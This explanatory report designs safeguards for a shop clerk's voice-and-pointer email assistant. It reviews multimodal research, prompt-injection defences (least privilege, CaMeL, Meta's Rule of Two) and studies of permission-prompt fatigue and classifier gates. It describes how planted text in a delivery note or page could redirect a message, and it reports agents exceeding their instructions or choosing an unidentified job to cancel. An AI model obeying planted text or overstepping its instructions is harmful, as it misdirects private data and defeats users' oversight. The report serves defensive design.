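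In *Mutual disambiguation of recognition errors in a multimodal architecture* (1999), Oviatt measured how often voice and pen input corrected each other's recognition errors. Eight native English speakers and eight accented non-native speakers gave commands to QuickSet using both channels. One command in eight was recognized correctly only because of these corrections, including 15% of commands from non-native speakers and 8.5% from native speakers. The error rate for speech fell by 41%. Speech recognition alone was 9.5 percentage points worse for non-native speakers, but with both channels the two groups no longer differed significantly. Oviatt reviews this experiment and a second one in *Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface*.

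In the other experiment, 22 native speakers used QuickSet in a quiet room and while walking through a cafeteria. Mutual disambiguation accounted for one in seven correct commands. It reduced errors by 19% with a noise-cancelling microphone and by 35% with the device's built-in one, so the second channel helped more when the speech input was poor.

Each QuickSet command fitted only certain gestures, so a gesture could rule out many wrong words. The shop's assistant lacks this advantage. Pointing at a delivery note might help it distinguish "send this" from "end this", but not "Maria" from "Mario". *Cognitive Principles in Robust Multimodal Interpretation* (2011) reports that, even in a system designed for speech and gesture, only 29 of 92 misrecognised references still led to the right object. If the assistant recovered from the same share of its 125 errors, about 85 would remain.

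Newer work finds smaller and more selective gains. Ghaleb, Wong and Kobrock (2026), in *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue*, trained models to identify which of 16 unfamiliar objects a person was describing on a video call. Accuracy was 43.8% from the transcript alone and 46.1% with the speaker's hand gestures added. Gestures raised accuracy from 18.8% to 25.7% where the transcript model was least sure, but made results slightly worse where it was fairly confident. The study differs from Oviatt's experiment in that the transcripts came from people rather than a speech recogniser, and the gestures depicted objects instead of pointing at them.

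A second channel can mislead a model. In the same study, when the researchers swapped in a gesture from a different description, accuracy fell to 36.6%, below the 38.5% for speech alone in that test. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a general model for text and images, and found no clear benefit from gestures. A large model given both inputs may not use them to check each other.

Deliberate pointing is better evidence of what a speaker means than gaze is. In *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context*, Bovo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2025) recorded six pairs of people discussing a virtual apartment. Adding gaze and pointing data to the transcript improved GPT-4's accuracy at interpreting words like "this" and "it" by 26.5%. Objects that people pointed at with a virtual laser were the ones they meant about 95% of the time, compared with about 72% for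 objects they looked at. But individual pointing accompanied fewer than half of these words, while gaze data was almost always available.

A mouse pointer resting on the page is probably closer to a glance than to deliberate pointing. The assistant should therefore rely on the pointer when the clerk says "this" and has just selected something. If the clerk says "send the invoice" while the pointer rests on a delivery note, the assistant should ask which one they mean or ignore the pointer. It also shouldn't require both voice and pointer, since *VoiceAlign* (2026) warns that a second channel doesn't help people whose impairments prevent them from using it.

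### Giving the assistant less access

Mutual disambiguation helps only with accidental errors. An attacker who controls the page can make every channel point to the same wrong action, so some guardrails have to limit the damage whichever channel fails. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI tells companies that such limits must hold even when an agent makes a mistake.

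The shop's assistant only needs to read the selected text, look up a name and send one message, so the shop can remove its ability to read the inbox, delete anything or open other sites. Planted text in a delivery note then can't make it search the clerk's email for passwords.

Without access to the inbox, the assistant can't carry out "send this with the photo Maria asked for last week". Each new ability also needs more configuration, which is why Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolated environments as safe but high-maintenance. And an assistant can do the wrong thing with access it legitimately has, such as sending the note to the wrong Maria. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described similar mistakes by agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than expected.

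### Separating the reader from the sender

A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains one version, CaMeL, which builds on an earlier proposal by Willison. For the clerk's request, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model receives only the clerk's request and writes a short program: take the selected text, look up Maria and send the text to her.
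2. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts the note from the order page.
3. Ordinary code runs the program and labels every value with its source.
4. Before sending, the code checks a rule, for example that the recipient's address came from the address book.

An instruction in the note to send the message elsewhere may cause the reading model to return the wrong text, but that model can't add a step to the program or choose a tool. The labels matter because a program with the right steps can still use bad data. If the planning model had used the reading model to find Maria's address on the page, planted text could have supplied the attacker's address. The code would then have blocked the message because the address was labeled as coming from the page.

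*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) cites benchmark results in which a similar split reduced successful prompt injections to zero. The loss of usefulness depends on the task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss comparatively modest on tool-calling tasks. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), however, the design can't handle tasks in which untrusted content has to determine the next step, such as "Follow the returns instructions on this page."

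Agents that work from screenshots lose much more, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) had a planner write all the steps in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. This kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance on the OSWorld desktop tasks. A deceptive screen could also steer the agent down the wrong branch, for example to a hostile website.

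The shop can avoid most of this loss because its assistant does only one job, with the same steps every time. If the assistant sends email through the mail service's API, it never has to interpret the webmail page.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick test of whether a design carries too much risk from prompt injection. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside world. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it should run only with human supervision or another reliable check.

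The shop's assistant has all three, since it reads a customer's note, uses private order details and sends email. The team could remove any one of them.

| Property removed | What the assistant becomes | What the clerk loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only text written by shop staff | It can't send delivery notes |
| Private data | It works without the order system or address book | It can't open the order or find Maria |
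| Sending | It prepares a draft, and the clerk sends it | One more step per message |

Leaving the sending to the clerk is the only practical choice here. For other features, an agent can sometimes change properties partway through. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet freely, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule addresses only the worst results of prompt injection, so an assistant can satisfy it and still confuse the two Marias. Planted text could also put a false delivery time in the draft. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without thinking.

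### People who approve without reading

Evidence from coding agents suggests that users often approve permission prompts carelessly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent. The figure in an earlier Anthropic article was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic included one prompt with a clearly dangerous command in each session, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

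Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and the testers risked nothing of their own because they were working in someone else's project. Still, the decline during a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

Smaller studies had similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review were partly to blame in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, the user had turned prompts off or otherwise allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

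Setting permission rules in advance protected users less well than approving each action individually in a test by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who approved every action individually blocked 60% of these seven, while those who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 40%. The rule-setting group had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. They may have wanted some of those actions, since a traveller might welcome the agent's offer of $12 insurance.

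Better prompts help, but they have a drawback. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one case, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the file to be sent also contained the raw invoices. A conventional prompt briefly described the action. The best prompt quoted the restriction, named the file and recipient, and stated in one sentence what the file contained and where it would go.

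| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Full list of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with so few participants, the difference between that and the full list could be due to chance.

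If the shop's clerks behaved like these volunteers, a conventional prompt on all 1,000 requests would let through about 69 of the 125 errors. The best prompt would let through about 30, but clerks would also refuse about 124 correct requests, up from 73 with the conventional prompt. These are rough estimates. Clerks might make better decisions than the volunteers because they know the Marias they deal with, but they might also stop paying attention sooner because they would see far fewer bad requests.

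The shop should therefore interrupt the clerk less often and make each question harder to answer without thinking. If only one Maria is in the address book and the selection contains no private data, the assistant can send the note after a short delay with an undo button. If there are two, it can show "Maria, warehouse" and "Maria, lamp supplier" with neither preselected, so the clerk has to choose. People seem to engage with substantive decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

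Asking the agent to check itself is a weak substitute. In *SEAM* (2026), agents often failed to use a warning they had read on an earlier screen. Asking them whether anything should stop the action lowered harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points.

### False alarms and missed actions

A classifier doesn't get tired, but it still makes mistakes. Anthropic describes a two-stage version of auto mode, in which a fast check errs on the side of blocking and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast check alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

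If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be justified, even with both stages. Auto mode makes this tolerable by returning the refusal to Claude, which usually finds another way, and by involving the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The shop's assistant has fewer alternatives. If a gate blocks the note to Maria, the assistant has to save it as a draft or ask the clerk.

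### One layer for everything, or one for each channel

A team could put a single gate in front of every action, whichever channel the request came through. This is simpler to maintain, and a new channel is protected from its first day. It also stops an attacker from avoiding a strong filter on one channel by using another. Anthropic is moving in this direction. In late October it began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, although its published tests cover only Claude Code.

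A uniform gate may lack the evidence it needs. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the pages the agent has read, so a page can't influence it directly. If the shop used such a gate, the user's message would be a transcript. When the recogniser writes "Mario" for "Maria", or transcribes a whole sentence from a video, the gate would check the action against the wrong words and find a match.

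Guards built for each channel can use the recogniser's alternative guesses, the outline on the screen and the source of each piece of text. They can also account for measured differences between channels. In Anthropic's tests, for example, one filter stopped most attacks in code but made little difference on screens. But these guards require more work, and each protects only its own channel. The table compares the two approaches for the clerk's request.

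| Problem | Uniform gate on sending | Guards for each channel |
|---|---|---|
| A video says "send this to Maria" | Lets it through | The speech key prevents it |
| The recogniser writes "Mario" | Lets it through | Catches it if "Maria" was a close second guess |
| Two people are called Maria | Catches it only if it receives both matches | The address lookup catches it |
| The selection includes a home address | May catch it | The outline and preview may catch it |
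| Planted text adds an outside recipient | Catches it, because the clerk named only Maria | The page filter may miss it |
| The team adds photos as an input | Still checks the message | No protection until someone builds a guard |

The uniform gate is stronger against attacks and new inputs, while the separate guards are better at catching honest mistakes about what the clerk meant. In an example from Anthropic that resembles the two Marias, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. The classifier blocks such an action because the user never identified that job, but it can't distinguish a job the agent found in a list from one it made up.

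The shop could combine the two by giving its gate a short record from each channel: the transcript with its close alternatives, the identifier of the selected item, every matching contact, and the source of the text and address. Ordinary code can then apply fixed rules to that record, such as asking the user whenever more than one contact matches and refusing any recipient whose address came from a page. None of the studies above tests this arrangement, so the team would have to try it on recordings of real requests, including some with background speech and planted notes.

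If there isn't time to build all of it before launch, the assistant can start by preparing drafts. The clerk then has to spot the wrong Maria, but clerks' corrections will show which mistakes are common enough to need their own guard.
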